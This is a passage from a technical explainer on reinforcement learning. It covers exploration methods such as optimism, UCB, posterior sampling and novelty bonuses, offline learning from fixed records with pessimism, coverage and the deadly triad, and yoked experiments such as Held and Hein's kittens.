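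In a world with many states, the difference can be far greater. The standard example is a *combination lock*, such as one with 20 positions in a row and two possible moves at each. One move takes the agent to the next position, and the other sends it back to the start. The correct move can differ from position to position, and the only reward is at the end.

Until the agent finds the reward, it has no reason to prefer one move to the other, so a greedy agent that breaks ties at random and an ε-greedy agent both move at random. Let $E_n$ be the average number of steps that random play needs to get through $n$ positions. After getting through $n-1$ of them, the agent makes one more move, and half the time it has to start again. This gives $E_n = E_{n-1} + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}E_n$, so $E_n = 2E_{n-1} + 2$, and each extra position roughly doubles the time. The solution is $E_n = 2^{n+1} - 2$, which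 for 20 positions is 2,097,150 steps on average.

Getting through the lock takes much longer if the correct moves carry a small penalty, because the agent then learns to prefer the wrong move everywhere. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, it makes the correct move only 5% of the time and would need around $10^{26}$ steps to get through.

ε-greedy exploration has two faults here. It chooses each random action independently of the one before, so it can't carry out a plan that takes 20 steps. It also ignores how much the agent already knows. An agent that has tried a bad move a thousand times is as likely to pick it at random as one it has never tried.

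### Assuming the best about the unknown

An agent can avoid both faults by acting as if whatever it hasn't tried enough were as good as it could possibly be. Either it turns out to be right, or it learns something. Russell and Norvig's *exploration function*, which Virginia Tech's slides reproduce, is a simple version:

$$f(u,n) = \begin{cases} R^+ & \text{if } n < N_e \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

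$$U^+(s) \leftarrow R(s) + \gamma \max_a f\left(\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, U^+(s'),\; N(s,a)\right)$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$, and $R^+$ is an optimistic guess at the best value it could get in any state. The agent treats an action as worth $R^+$ until it has tried that action $N_e$ times. Because the optimistic values $U^+$ also appear on the right-hand side, they spread backwards from unexplored states to the states that lead to them. An agent at one end of the board will therefore set out for an unexplored square at the other end.

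On the combination lock, moves always have the same result, so one try of each is enough. With $N_e = 1$, each trip from the start ends either at the reward or with a wrong move that the agent has not tried before. There is one wrong move per position, so the failed trips take at most 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps. The successful trip takes 20 more, for at most 230 in total. A lock of length $n$ takes at most $n(n+3)/2$ steps, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. With random play, doubling the length from 20 to 40 would multiply the time by about a million.

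When outcomes are random, the choice of $N_e$ matters. An agent that tries A and B ten times each and then acts greedily still has the 1.5% chance of abandoning B. *Upper confidence bounds* avoid this by letting the optimism shrink gradually and grow again if the agent neglects an arm. The best-known version, UCB1, chooses the arm with the highest

$$\bar{r}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{r}_i$ is the average payment of arm $i$ so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $t$ is the total number of tries. If the agent tries A and B once each and B fails, it chooses A twice more and then returns to B on its fifth try. It never gives up on an arm completely, but it returns to bad arms less and less often. The standard bound puts its regret in this problem at no more than about 370 after a million steps, compared with the greedy agent's 75,000.

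The same idea works with Q-learning. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) adds a bonus to the target of each update, and an extended analysis, *Is Q-Learning Provably Efficient?* (2020), writes the rule as

$$Q_h(x,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\, Q_h(x,a) + \alpha_t\left[r_h(x,a) + V_{h+1}(x') + b_t\right]$$

for step $h$ of an episode with $H$ steps, where $t$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $x$ at that step. The bonus $b_t$ is proportional to $\sqrt{H^3/t}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The learning rate is $\alpha_t = (H+1)/(H+t)$, which gives recent targets more weight than a plain average would, so that early and badly informed values fade quickly. With bonuses, regret grows with the square root of the number of steps and only polynomially with the length of an episode. With ε-greedy exploration and values that start at zero, the same algorithm can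 need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length.

*R-max*, which Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced in 2002, combines optimism with a learned model. The agent calls a state-action pair "known" once it has tried it $m$ times. It assumes that every unknown pair leads to the maximum reward forever, which is worth $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, and follows the best policy for this imaginary world. If that policy rarely meets an unknown pair, the imaginary world is accurate wherever the agent goes, and the policy is nearly optimal. Otherwise the agent has a good chance of trying an unknown pair. Each pair becomes known after $m$ tries, so with high probability the number of steps on which the agent does badly is polynomial in the size of the problem.

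R-max's weakness is that it ignores everything the agent has seen of a state-action pair until the agent has tried that pair $m$ times, and the proofs require a large $m$. *The many faces of optimism* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2008) instead combines optimism with model building in a new algorithm, which also finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm was robust and more efficient than the methods it built on.

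Theorists now know how good such methods can be. Consider $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, where the rules may differ from step to step within an episode. In the worst case, no algorithm can keep its regret below the order of

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{SAH^3K},\; HK\right\}$$

The limit includes the term $HK$ because an agent can't lose more than all the reward. Earlier optimistic algorithms reached this limit only after a long start-up phase. The first of them needed about $S^3AH^3$ episodes, which is 128 million for 20 states, two actions and 20 steps. In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved that a modified optimistic algorithm matches the limit for every $K$, apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit in the same example falls below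 $HK$ after about 800 episodes, and the average loss after 80,000 episodes is about 2 out of a possible 20 per episode.

These results assume that each episode starts afresh, so no mistake has effects beyond its own episode. They also assume that the agent can test its optimistic estimates by acting. A learner with only a fixed record can't do that, and usually does better by being pessimistic about what it hasn't seen.

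### Acting on a random guess

Posterior sampling, or *Thompson sampling*, uses random draws instead of optimism to choose what to try. William Thompson proposed it in 1933. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the world, draws one model at random from it, and does whatever would be best if that model were true. It then updates the distribution with what it observes.

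Suppose the agent initially considers all payment rates for B equally likely, and its first try of B fails. The probability that B pays more than half the time is then 1/4, so the agent tries B again with probability 1/4. This probability falls to 1/8 after two straight failures and to about 1 in 2,000 after ten. The agent tries bad arms less and less often without ruling any out completely, and nobody has to choose the size of a bonus.

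In a world with many states, the agent has to stick to one guess long enough to act on it. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes a chain of states with the agent in the middle and a reward at either the far left or the far right, $N$ steps away. If the agent draws a new guess at every step, it wanders back and forth and needs at least $2^N$ episodes on average to reach a reward. If it draws one guess per episode, it walks straight to one end and learns where the reward is after a single episode.

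*Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (PSRL), the method for whole episodes, has worked well for years, but its theory lagged behind that of optimism. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) largely closed the gap by proving that unmodified PSRL has regret of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, apart from logarithmic factors and a smaller term, whatever distribution the agent starts with. Earlier proofs for unmodified PSRL either gave weaker bounds or relied on special assumptions, for example that learning about one state gives the agent no information about another.

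The proof begins with a simple fact. Before episode $k$, the true world $M^*$ and the sampled world $M_k$ have the same probability distribution, given what the agent knows. On average, then, the best policy for the sampled world is worth as much there as the best policy for the true world is worth in the true world. The expected regret of the episode therefore equals

$$E\left[V^{\pi_k}_{M_k} - V^{\pi_k}_{M^*}\right]$$

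which is how much better the chosen policy $\pi_k$ does in the imagined world than in the real one. This difference shrinks as the agent learns how the states it visits behave. The hard part is that the sampled transition probabilities and the sampled values come from the same draw, so their errors are linked. Goo and Hong deal with this by comparing both worlds with the frequencies that the agent has actually observed.

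The result covers only the average regret over worlds drawn from the agent's starting distribution, so it gives no bound for a world that this distribution rules out. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* reports simulations in which an agent that started with a poorly chosen distribution learned more slowly. The result also requires the agent to draw exactly from its updated distribution, which can be very hard. When there are few episodes, the extra term, of order $S^2AH^2$, can be larger than the main one.

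Posterior sampling often does better than optimism with the bonuses that theory prescribes. The tutorial simulates an agent that recommends ten of 50 items in each round. Its total regret was 183 with posterior sampling, 711 with the standard UCB1 bonus and 334 with no exploration. A tenth of the standard bonus reduced regret to 160, slightly better than posterior sampling, but someone had to find the right size. Osband and Van Roy (2017) argue in *On Optimistic versus Randomized Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that practical optimistic methods lose efficiency because they add a separate bonus for each state and action. Suppose an episode has 20 steps, and the agent's estimate for each has an independent error of typical size 1. The errors partly cancel, so the total is typically off by about 4.5. An agent that adds a bonus of 1 for every step raises its estimate of the total by 20,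 so it spends time on possibilities that its data have practically ruled out.

One weakness of posterior sampling is that it ignores how much time is left. With one step to go, an agent facing the new arm from earlier, which has a 30% chance of always paying 1, would still try it 30% of the time and lose 0.2 on average each time it did. Posterior sampling also never chooses an action just for the information. For example, there might be 100 arms, exactly one of which pays 1, and a sign that pays nothing but shows which arm it is. Looking at the sign is never the best action in any world the agent might draw, so the agent tries one arm after another and needs 50.5 tries on average to find the right one, when a single look would have been enough. An optimistic agent would also never look at the sign.

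### Rewards for novelty and information

Another approach is to pay the agent for exploring. The designer adds a bonus to the real reward, for example

$$r^+(s,a) = r(s,a) + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

and the agent maximises the sum with an ordinary learning algorithm. In a small world, with a suitable $\beta$, this is another form of optimism and has similar guarantees. In a large one, the agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice, so the counts are useless. Designers then use a model that estimates how familiar a state looks. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, point out that this works well only if the model's idea of similarity suits the task. Two camera images may differ in a thousand details that have nothing to do with the reward.

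Designers can also reward surprise. The agent learns to predict what will happen next and gets a bonus when its prediction is wrong. The bonus leads the agent away from what it already understands, but it can also keep the agent watching a television that shows random images, since the agent will never learn to predict them. In *random network distillation*, the agent instead trains one neural network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The bonus is the imitation error, which is large for unfamiliar states and shrinks with practice. The agent no longer gets a bonus just because an outcome is random, although a screen with an endless supply of new pictures can still look novel.

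Information gain measures, in bits, how much an observation is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty. It differs from surprise: each flip of a fair coin carries one bit of surprise, but an agent that already knows the coin is fair learns nothing about the world from watching it land. One try of the new arm yields 0.88 bits of information because it settles a question whose two possible answers had probabilities of 30% and 70%.

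In the simplest form of *information-directed sampling*, the agent chooses the action with the lowest ratio of squared expected regret to information gained about which action is best. With the 100 arms, looking at the sign has an expected regret of 1 and yields 6.6 bits, for a ratio of 0.15. Trying an arm has an expected regret of 0.99 and yields only 0.08 bits, for a ratio of about 12, so the agent looks at the sign. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) uses the same ratio to show that the regret of posterior sampling depends only on the uncertainty that matters for choosing well.

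The agent still needs a probability distribution over possible worlds to calculate any of this, and for large problems it has at best a rough approximation. It also has to look further than the next observation, because sometimes the useful information is many steps away and there is nothing to learn on the way there.

### Exploring over many steps

Osband and colleagues say an agent does *deep exploration* when it considers what its actions will allow it to learn later. In their example, a diver starts in the top left corner of an $N$ by $N$ grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner is equally likely to hold treasure, worth 1, or a bomb, worth −1. The diver reaches it only by moving right every time, and each move right subtracts 0.01/$N$ from the reward. Two buttons control the direction, and the diver has to learn on each square which one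 moves it right.

A greedy diver expects nothing from the chest on average, so it avoids the small cost of going there. A diver that values information only one step ahead does no better. Once it knows which button is which on the first square, pressing the right one costs something and teaches it nothing new. Optimists assume that the chest contains treasure and keep going right. A diver that uses posterior sampling does so in about half of its episodes. For a grid of 20 by 20 squares, Osband and colleagues' analysis gives these learning times:

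| How the diver explores | Episodes needed to learn the best policy |
|---|---|
| Goes right whenever it knows how | 10.5 on average |
| Optimism | At most 20 |
| Posterior sampling | About 40 |
| Greedy with random actions | Of the order of a million |
| Greedy, or valuing information one step ahead | Usually never learns |

Going right whenever possible is the fastest method here, but it works only for this puzzle. Osband and colleagues developed *randomised value functions* to make posterior sampling practical for larger problems. Before each episode, the agent adds random noise to the rewards in its records, fits a value function to the altered data, and acts greedily on it for the whole episode. The noise averages out where the agent has plenty of data, so the values there hardly change, but where data is scarce they vary a lot between episodes and are sometimes high enough to make the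 agent explore.

Most practical systems that use neural networks still explore by adding small random changes to each action. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) examines why better methods have been unreliable. Its method trains a set of value functions, each the sum of a fixed random function and a trainable network. The network learns to cancel the random function wherever there are data. Where there are no data, the value functions still disagree, and the size of the disagreement shows how uncertain the agent's estimates are.

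They found three ways for this to fail. First, with the usual random functions, the disagreement also vanished in the gaps between clusters of data, where the agent should have remained uncertain. They replaced these functions with sums of random waves, for which uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Second, in temporal-difference learning, the random functions also affected the targets and acted like noise in the reward. They fixed this by training the estimates of reward and uncertainty separately. Third, the bonus keeps changing as the agent explores, and the networks gradually lost their ability to keep up with it. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, the agent eventually stopped reaching new places. Occasionally moving the exploration networks' weights part of the way back to random values kept it exploring.

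The DEVOTE algorithm, which uses all three remedies, reached more new states and earned more reward than strong competitors on a range of simulated control tasks. This is good evidence that the problems can be fixed in simulation, where a failed attempt does little harm. For physical systems, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* still lists as an open problem how to explore stably, safely and efficiently at the same time.

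### When the world supplies the variety

Some agents do well without exploring on purpose. A classic example is TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which learned by playing against itself and always chose the move that looked best. Two dice can fall in 21 different ways, so even a player that always chooses this way keeps reaching new positions. In a game without dice, such as chess, two copies of a greedy player that breaks ties the same way every time would repeat the same game until their estimates changed.

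Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that greedy behaviour is enough when the agent knows the rewards and how its actions work, and the only unknown is an outside process that it can observe but can't influence. A baker who decides each morning how many loaves to bake is in this position, as long as the baker can see how many people came to buy bread. The baker can then work out what the day's profit would have been for any number of loaves, so there is no need to try them all. One simple greedy method for such problems has regret of order $H^2|\Xi|\sqrt{K}$, where $|\Xi|$ is the number of states of the outside process. The number of actions doesn't appear in the formula.

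But if the baker sells out at noon and doesn't see how many customers leave empty-handed, baking more is the only way to find out how many loaves would have sold. The choice then affects what the baker learns, so the guarantee no longer applies. Liang and colleagues show that if the rewards or the effects of actions are unknown, the regret of purely greedy learning can grow in proportion to time.

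Whether variety helps a greedy agent also depends on how rewards relate to situations. Slivkins and colleagues studied agents that face a different situation in each round, such as a website with a new visitor each time. If rewards follow a linear formula and the situations are diverse enough, a greedy agent succeeds, because what it learns from one visitor carries over to others. If the agent knows only that similar situations have similar rewards, greedy behaviour fails in almost every case.

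## Learning to act from a fixed record

All of these exploration rules assume that the learner can try things out. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the learner tries to find a good policy from a fixed record, without interacting further with the environment that produced it. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, give health records and logs of human driving as examples of plentiful data from fields where experiments are costly and risky. The learned policy can improve on the recorded behaviour only by sometimes acting differently, which means relying on actions for which the learner has little evidence.

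### How a wrong guess spreads

Suppose a Q-learner receives a long record of the best policy on the board. The record covers seven squares and shows only one move from each. The learner gives every action a starting value of 1 and replays the record until its table stops changing.

To update the recorded move up from (1,1), Q-learning uses the value of the best action on the square where the agent lands. That square always has an untried action still worth 1, so the value of moving up settles at −0.04 + 1 = 0.96. The same happens to the other recorded moves, except at (3,2), where slips into the bad exit bring the value down to 0.76. The untried moves stay at 1 because nothing in the record can change them. The learner therefore prefers an untried move on every square, and at (3,3) it does not move right into the good exit.

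An active learner with the same table would try those moves, see where they led and lower their values, so optimistic starting values work for it. The same values ruin an offline learner's policy because it can't try the moves and correct them. If the table starts at 0 instead, the offline learner keeps to the recorded moves and correctly values the start square at 0.705.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves that Q-learning on a fixed record finds the best policy for an imaginary world. In that world, outcomes are as frequent as in the record, and every untried action ends the episode with a reward equal to the action's initial estimated value. Fujimoto and colleagues call the resulting mistakes *extrapolation error*, meaning wrong values for actions that the data rarely or never contain.

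A neural network estimates the value of an untried action from similar actions, so nobody chooses that value directly. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and taking the maximum favors those that are too high. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate will be 1.54 on average. Bootstrapping then passes this error back to earlier states, where taking the maximum again can add to it.

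Fujimoto and colleagues tested a standard method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One agent acted and collected a million steps of data, and a second agent learned from those data without acting. The second agent did much worse, even when both learned from the same data at the same time. Its value estimates were unstable or grew out of control. A large and varied record didn't solve the problem. A record of a trained expert didn't solve it either, because the learner soon came to prefer actions unlike the expert's.

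### Caution and hope

A learner can protect itself by taking account of how much evidence it has. Suppose that action a has an average reward of 1.0 over 100 trials and action b has an average of 1.3 over two. A simple margin of error is $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of trials:

| Action | Trials | Average | Margin | Cautious score | Hopeful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
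| b | 2 | 1.3 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 2.01 |

An offline learner cannot test its choice and must keep using it whatever b is worth, so it should pick a, which has the higher cautious score. A learner that can test its choice should try b. If b is worth only 0.8, about 16 more typical tries will bring its hopeful score below a's, for a total loss of about 3.2. If b is worth 1.3, the learner gains 0.3 on every later step.

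Jin and colleagues call this caution *pessimism* and point out that it is the exploration bonus with its sign flipped. A short calculation shows why the sign matters. Let $\mu$ be the true average reward of an action, $\hat\mu$ its average in the record, $m$ its margin and $a^*$ the best action. If all the true averages lie within their margins, the action $\hat a$ with the highest cautious score satisfies

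$$\mu(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(\hat a) - m(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(a^*) - m(a^*) \;\ge\; \mu(a^*) - 2m(a^*)$$

A cautious learner loses at most twice the margin of the *best* action, so it needs good data only on that action. By the same reasoning, a hopeful learner loses at most twice the margin of the action it *chooses*. Online, that margin shrinks each time it tries that action, but offline it stays the same.

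Caution matters most when the record contains many rarely tried actions, because one of them will probably look good by luck. Suppose a good action gave a reward of 1 in 80% of its thousand trials, and 100 bad actions, each tried twice, have a 20% chance of giving a reward of 1 on each trial. The chance that at least one bad action gave the reward both times is 98%. A learner that picks the action with the highest average reward would then choose a bad one. The cautious score of a bad action rewarded both times is 0.29, against 0.77 for the good one.

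But pessimism isn't always the better choice. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied learners that add or subtract a margin of this kind in problems with a single state. With a suitable margin, pessimistic, neutral and optimistic learners all have the best possible worst-case loss, apart from logarithmic factors. When there are two actions, the pessimistic learner and the optimistic learner are equally likely to do better than the other.

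The case for pessimism gets stronger with more actions. If the record contains plenty of data on five of ten actions, chosen at random, and one trial of each of the others, Xiao and colleagues' formula gives pessimism the better guarantee with a probability of at least 99.6%. Optimism works better if the people who made the record tried all the bad actions and neglected the good ones. Choosing pessimism therefore means assuming that they knew roughly what they were doing, which seems reasonable for doctors and drivers.

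### The main methods

One family of methods keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. In Fujimoto and colleagues' method, a generative model learns which actions the record contains in each kind of situation and generates similar ones. The agent adjusts these actions slightly and takes the one with the highest estimated value. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in a finite world without randomness, a version that stores its value estimates in a table does at least as well as the recorded behaviour from any state in the record.

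A learner with a fixed record can also do better than plain imitation. If one recorded trial goes from A through B to a dead end, and another goes from C through B to the goal, the learner can work out how to get from A through B to the goal, although no trial took that route.

Other methods lower the value of poorly recorded actions. Jin and colleagues subtract a penalty $b(s,a)$ at each step of the calculation:

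$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat V(s') - b(s,a)$$

The hats mark estimates from the record, and the penalty is large where data are scarce. Bootstrapping now helps the learner because it carries the penalties back to earlier states, so the learner also avoids states where every available action is uncertain.

*Implicit Q-learning* never asks for the value of an unrecorded action. It replaces the maximum with a lopsided average over recorded actions, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, write as the value $V$ that minimises

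$$E\left[\,\left|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)\right| u^2\,\right], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when the action is worth less than $V$ and 0 otherwise. If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 1, then $\tau = 0.5$ gives the ordinary average of 0.5, and $\tau = 0.9$ gives 0.9. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best recorded action but never exceeds it.

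### What the record has to contain

None of these methods can find a good action that the record leaves out. *Coverage* is how well the data include the states and actions that the policy to be learned would use. The usual measure compares the best policy $\pi^*$ with the policy $\pi_b$ that produced the record:

$$C^* = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d_h^{\pi_b}(s,a)}$$

Here $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. The best possible value of $C^*$ is 1, and $C^*$ is infinite if, at any step, the best policy sometimes takes an action in a state where the recording policy never takes it.

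The combination lock with 20 positions and 20-step episodes shows how much $C^*$ can vary. The best policy always makes the last correct move, while a random mover gets that far with probability $1/2^{20}$, so $C^*$ is about a million. For someone who makes the correct move 90% of the time, $C^*$ is only 8.2. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, on the order of $|S|H^2C^*/\epsilon^2$ samples are enough to get within $\epsilon$ of the best policy, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $H$ is the length of an episode. By this bound, the random mover's record would have to be over 100,000 times as long as that of the person who is right 90% of the time. If $C^*$ is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the recorded behaviour.

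*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that $C^*$ depends on the unknown best policy, so nobody can calculate it exactly from the data. An offline learner therefore can't check whether its record is good enough, but an active learner can improve its coverage as it acts.

### When even the best record is not enough

Zanette (2021), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an offline learner would succeed if it were given the best record anyone could plan in advance. The assumptions favor the learner. It knows $d$ features for every state and action, and the true value of each action under the best policy is a weighted sum of them, $Q^*(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta$, so only the $d$ weights are unknown. A helper chooses what to record, knowing every world the learner might face but not which one is real. For each recorded state and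 action, the learner gets the exact reward and transition probabilities, as if it had seen infinitely many trials.

Even so, Zanette proved that some infinite-horizon problems need a record whose size grows exponentially with the number of features. In one such problem, the agent can take a safe action worth 1/2 or choose any vector $a$ of $k$ non-negative numbers with length at most 1. Each possible world has a hidden unit vector $w$. After choosing $a$, the agent chooses again with probability $\min(1, a^\top w/\gamma)$, and otherwise the episode ends.

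In a good world, choosing $a$ also gives a reward of $a^\top w - \gamma$ if $a$ points almost exactly along $w$, and zero otherwise. Choosing $w$ itself gives a reward of $1-\gamma$ on every step forever, for a total discounted reward of 1. In a bad world, every vector gives zero reward.

An offline learner can tell a good world from a bad one only if the record includes a vector in the small region around $w$. The helper doesn't know $w$, so the record has to cover the region around every possible $w$. For $k$ = 20 and $\gamma$ = 0.99, Zanette's bound means the record needs more than 70 billion different choices. With any smaller record, there is some $w$ for which the learner can only guess whether to take the safe action.

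An active learner with the same exact feedback needs 21 tries. It first chooses a vector of length $\gamma$ along each of the 20 axes in turn. The probability of continuing after each choice is exactly one component of $w$, so after 20 choices it knows the whole direction. It then tries $w$ and sees whether that gives a reward. An offline learner could work out $w$ from a record of the same 20 choices, but it couldn't then try $w$. The helper can't include $w$ in the record either, because it has to plan the whole record before seeing any results.

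This is a worst case, and real tasks rarely have all the useful reward hidden in one tiny region. The result also has exceptions. With exact feedback and a fixed number of steps $H$, a well-chosen record of about $dH$ entries is enough, and Zanette lists several kinds of simple dynamics for which offline learning is easy. But real offline learners don't get exact feedback or a helper. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a well-planned record can replace interaction, though offline learning may still succeed on a particular task.

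### The deadly triad

Offline learning can also fail because combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data can make the calculation unstable. Researchers call this combination the *deadly triad*. Function approximation means the learner computes values from a limited set of adjustable numbers, as a neural network does, so changing one value also changes others.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an example with two states. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads back to itself. Every reward is 0 and the discount factor is 0.99, so both states are worth 0. Suppose the learner represents the values of states 1 and 2 as $w$ and $2w$. The correct value of $w$ is 0, but the learner starts at $w = 1$.

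An update at state 1 moves its value from 1 towards 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. This raises $w$, which also raises the value of state 2 and therefore the next target. An update at state 2 moves its value from 2 towards 1.98, so it lowers $w$ only slightly. With a learning rate of 0.1 and equal numbers of updates at the two states, $w$ grows by about 9% per round and exceeds 7,000 after 100 rounds.

An agent acting in this world would leave state 1 once and then stay in state 2, so almost all its updates would shrink $w$. $w$ grows only if more than about 4% of the updates are at state 1. Removing either of the other two ingredients also prevents the growth, because a table would store the two values separately and full returns would give targets of 0.

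The deadly triad does not always prevent learning. DQN combines all three ingredients and still learned to play many Atari games, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) notes. One likely reason is that DQN collects its own data, so the data stay fairly close to its current policy. Fujimoto and colleagues make this point about such methods in general. An offline learner's data don't follow its policy in this way.

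DQN also computes its targets from a *target network*, a copy of the value network that it updates only occasionally. In the two-state example this slows the growth of $w$, but with equal data on both states, $w$ still grows by about 19% each time the learner fits it to the old targets and updates the copy. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) develops more stable algorithms based on the same idea.

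### Long tasks

More data doesn't necessarily make offline learning work, even when coverage is good. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested standard offline methods on up to a billion recorded steps, about a thousand times the usual amount. The simulated tasks included rearranging eight cubes with a robot arm and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. The researchers made everything else easy by using exact positions instead of camera images and by ensuring that the record covered the necessary behaviour. Most of the methods still stopped improving well short of full success. All of them failed completely with the eight cubes, and networks up to 35 times larger didn't fix this.

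They blame the number of steps over which errors can build up, and tested this on combination locks with up to 4,096 positions. The record covered every move, so the learner didn't need to explore. Ordinary DQN, which bootstraps after each step, did worse as the lock got longer, and its errors were larger at positions further from the goal. A version that added up 64 recorded rewards before bootstrapping did much better, and it needs a chain of only 64 estimates to cover 4,096 positions.

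The drawback of this remedy is that the rewards in each stretch come from the recorded behaviour, which may not be good. Park and colleagues' own method, which also splits the task into subgoals, was the only one to make real progress on all four of their main tasks, but it didn't master them all.

Later work shortens the chain further. If the value of reaching goal $g$ from $s$ is $\gamma$ to the power of the distance, then for any point $w$ along the way

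$$V(s,g) \ge V(s,w)\,V(w,g)$$

The learner can estimate a long route by joining two shorter ones. *GTRL* (2026) explains that learning to reach a goal $T$ steps away then takes, at best, about $\log T$ rounds of updates instead of $T$, so a goal 1,024 steps away could take 10 rounds. *Transitive RL* (2025) found that this method handles long tasks better than temporal-difference learning or averaging returns. It applies only to reaching goals, and its value estimates are biased when outcomes are random.

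Another approach is to learn a model of the world from the record and train the policy in it. The policy may exploit the model's mistakes, which grow with every predicted step. *MAC-v2* (Park and Levine, 2026) makes fewer predictions by having the model predict the result of a whole group of actions at once. Earlier offline methods that learned from camera images usually simulated about five steps ahead, while MAC-v2 simulates more than 100.

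Its success rate on simulated tasks with two cubes was 53%, against 13% for the best of seven other methods. It reached 95% on a small button puzzle, against 22%, and 46% on a larger one, against 20%. On two movement-control tasks it scored 31 out of 100, below the best older method's 53. Offline learning from images has improved a great deal since 2025, but attempts at the harder of these tasks still fail about half the time.

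### Adding some online data

An offline learner that may also act a little can test its value estimates and find its mistakes. In *Hybrid RL* (2022), the learner fits action values to the old record, acts greedily on them, adds the results to the data and fits the values again. The greedy policy favours actions that the learner overestimates, so the new data correct the very errors that would remain if it had only the old record. The old record supplies evidence about good behaviour that the learner might take a long time to find by itself.

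Wang and colleagues tried a combination of this kind on 16 two-armed robots. Four of the eight tasks involved restocking groceries, and the other four were longer tasks of three to five minutes, such as making tea and packing shoes. After offline training, the shared policy scored 0.88 on average. Four hours of practice, or about 60 robot-hours, raised the average to 0.95. On the longer tasks, it rose from 0.79 to 0.91. People could take over to correct a robot, and the learner used those corrections too, so the gain didn't come from the robots' own trials alone.

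After the offline phase, some methods keep the trained policy and discard the record, while others keep the record and train a new policy from scratch. Each approach beats the other by a wide margin on some tasks. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, propose keeping whichever earns more reward on average, the trained policy or the behaviour in the record.

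The rule predicted the result in 45 of 63 simulated settings and was completely wrong in three. It was right in 43 of the 55 settings where the two clearly differed, but in only two of the eight where they were about equal and it predicted that the choice wouldn't matter.

Old data can also mislead if the world has since changed. Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, give an algorithm that provably benefits from old data when the data have good coverage or come from a similar enough environment, and otherwise ignores them and does as well as a purely online learner. The guarantee holds only when the world's dynamics have a special mathematical form.

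The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) notes that researchers have used only simulated robot control to test most methods for starting online learning from offline data. In health care, records are often sparse and biased, and there are few chances to experiment. A learner that starts from such a record may be too cautious at first, but bold exploration may do harm in situations the record doesn't cover.

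## Experiments in which a watcher and an actor share the same experience

An offline learner usually has different data from an agent that acts for itself. When the offline learner does worse, the cause may be the content of its data or its lack of influence over them. A *yoked design* separates these possibilities by pairing a passive subject with an active one and giving the passive subject exactly the experience that the active one produces. Both then learn from the same data, so any systematic difference in what they learn must come from who controls the data.

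However, a subject that chooses what to do next may learn more because it pays closer attention, or because its choices produce data that resolve its own uncertainty better than anyone else's. Giving the watcher and the actor the same data doesn't rule out either explanation.

### Kittens on a carousel

The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known yoked experiment in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked around freely, and a mechanism carried the other along in step, so both saw much the same things. The passive kitten could move its legs, but its steps didn't move it.

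Held and Hein then put the kittens on a *visual cliff*, a platform with a shallow step on one side and what looks like a deep drop on the other. The active kittens told the two sides apart, while the passive kittens showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that animals learn to guide their movements by sight only if they move themselves.

In 1970, Hein and colleagues tested whether the passive kittens had simply become reluctant to move. They used kittens that saw through one eye while they walked and through the other while they rode. The kittens passed the cliff test with the walking eye but failed it with the riding eye, whereas a general reluctance to move would have affected both.

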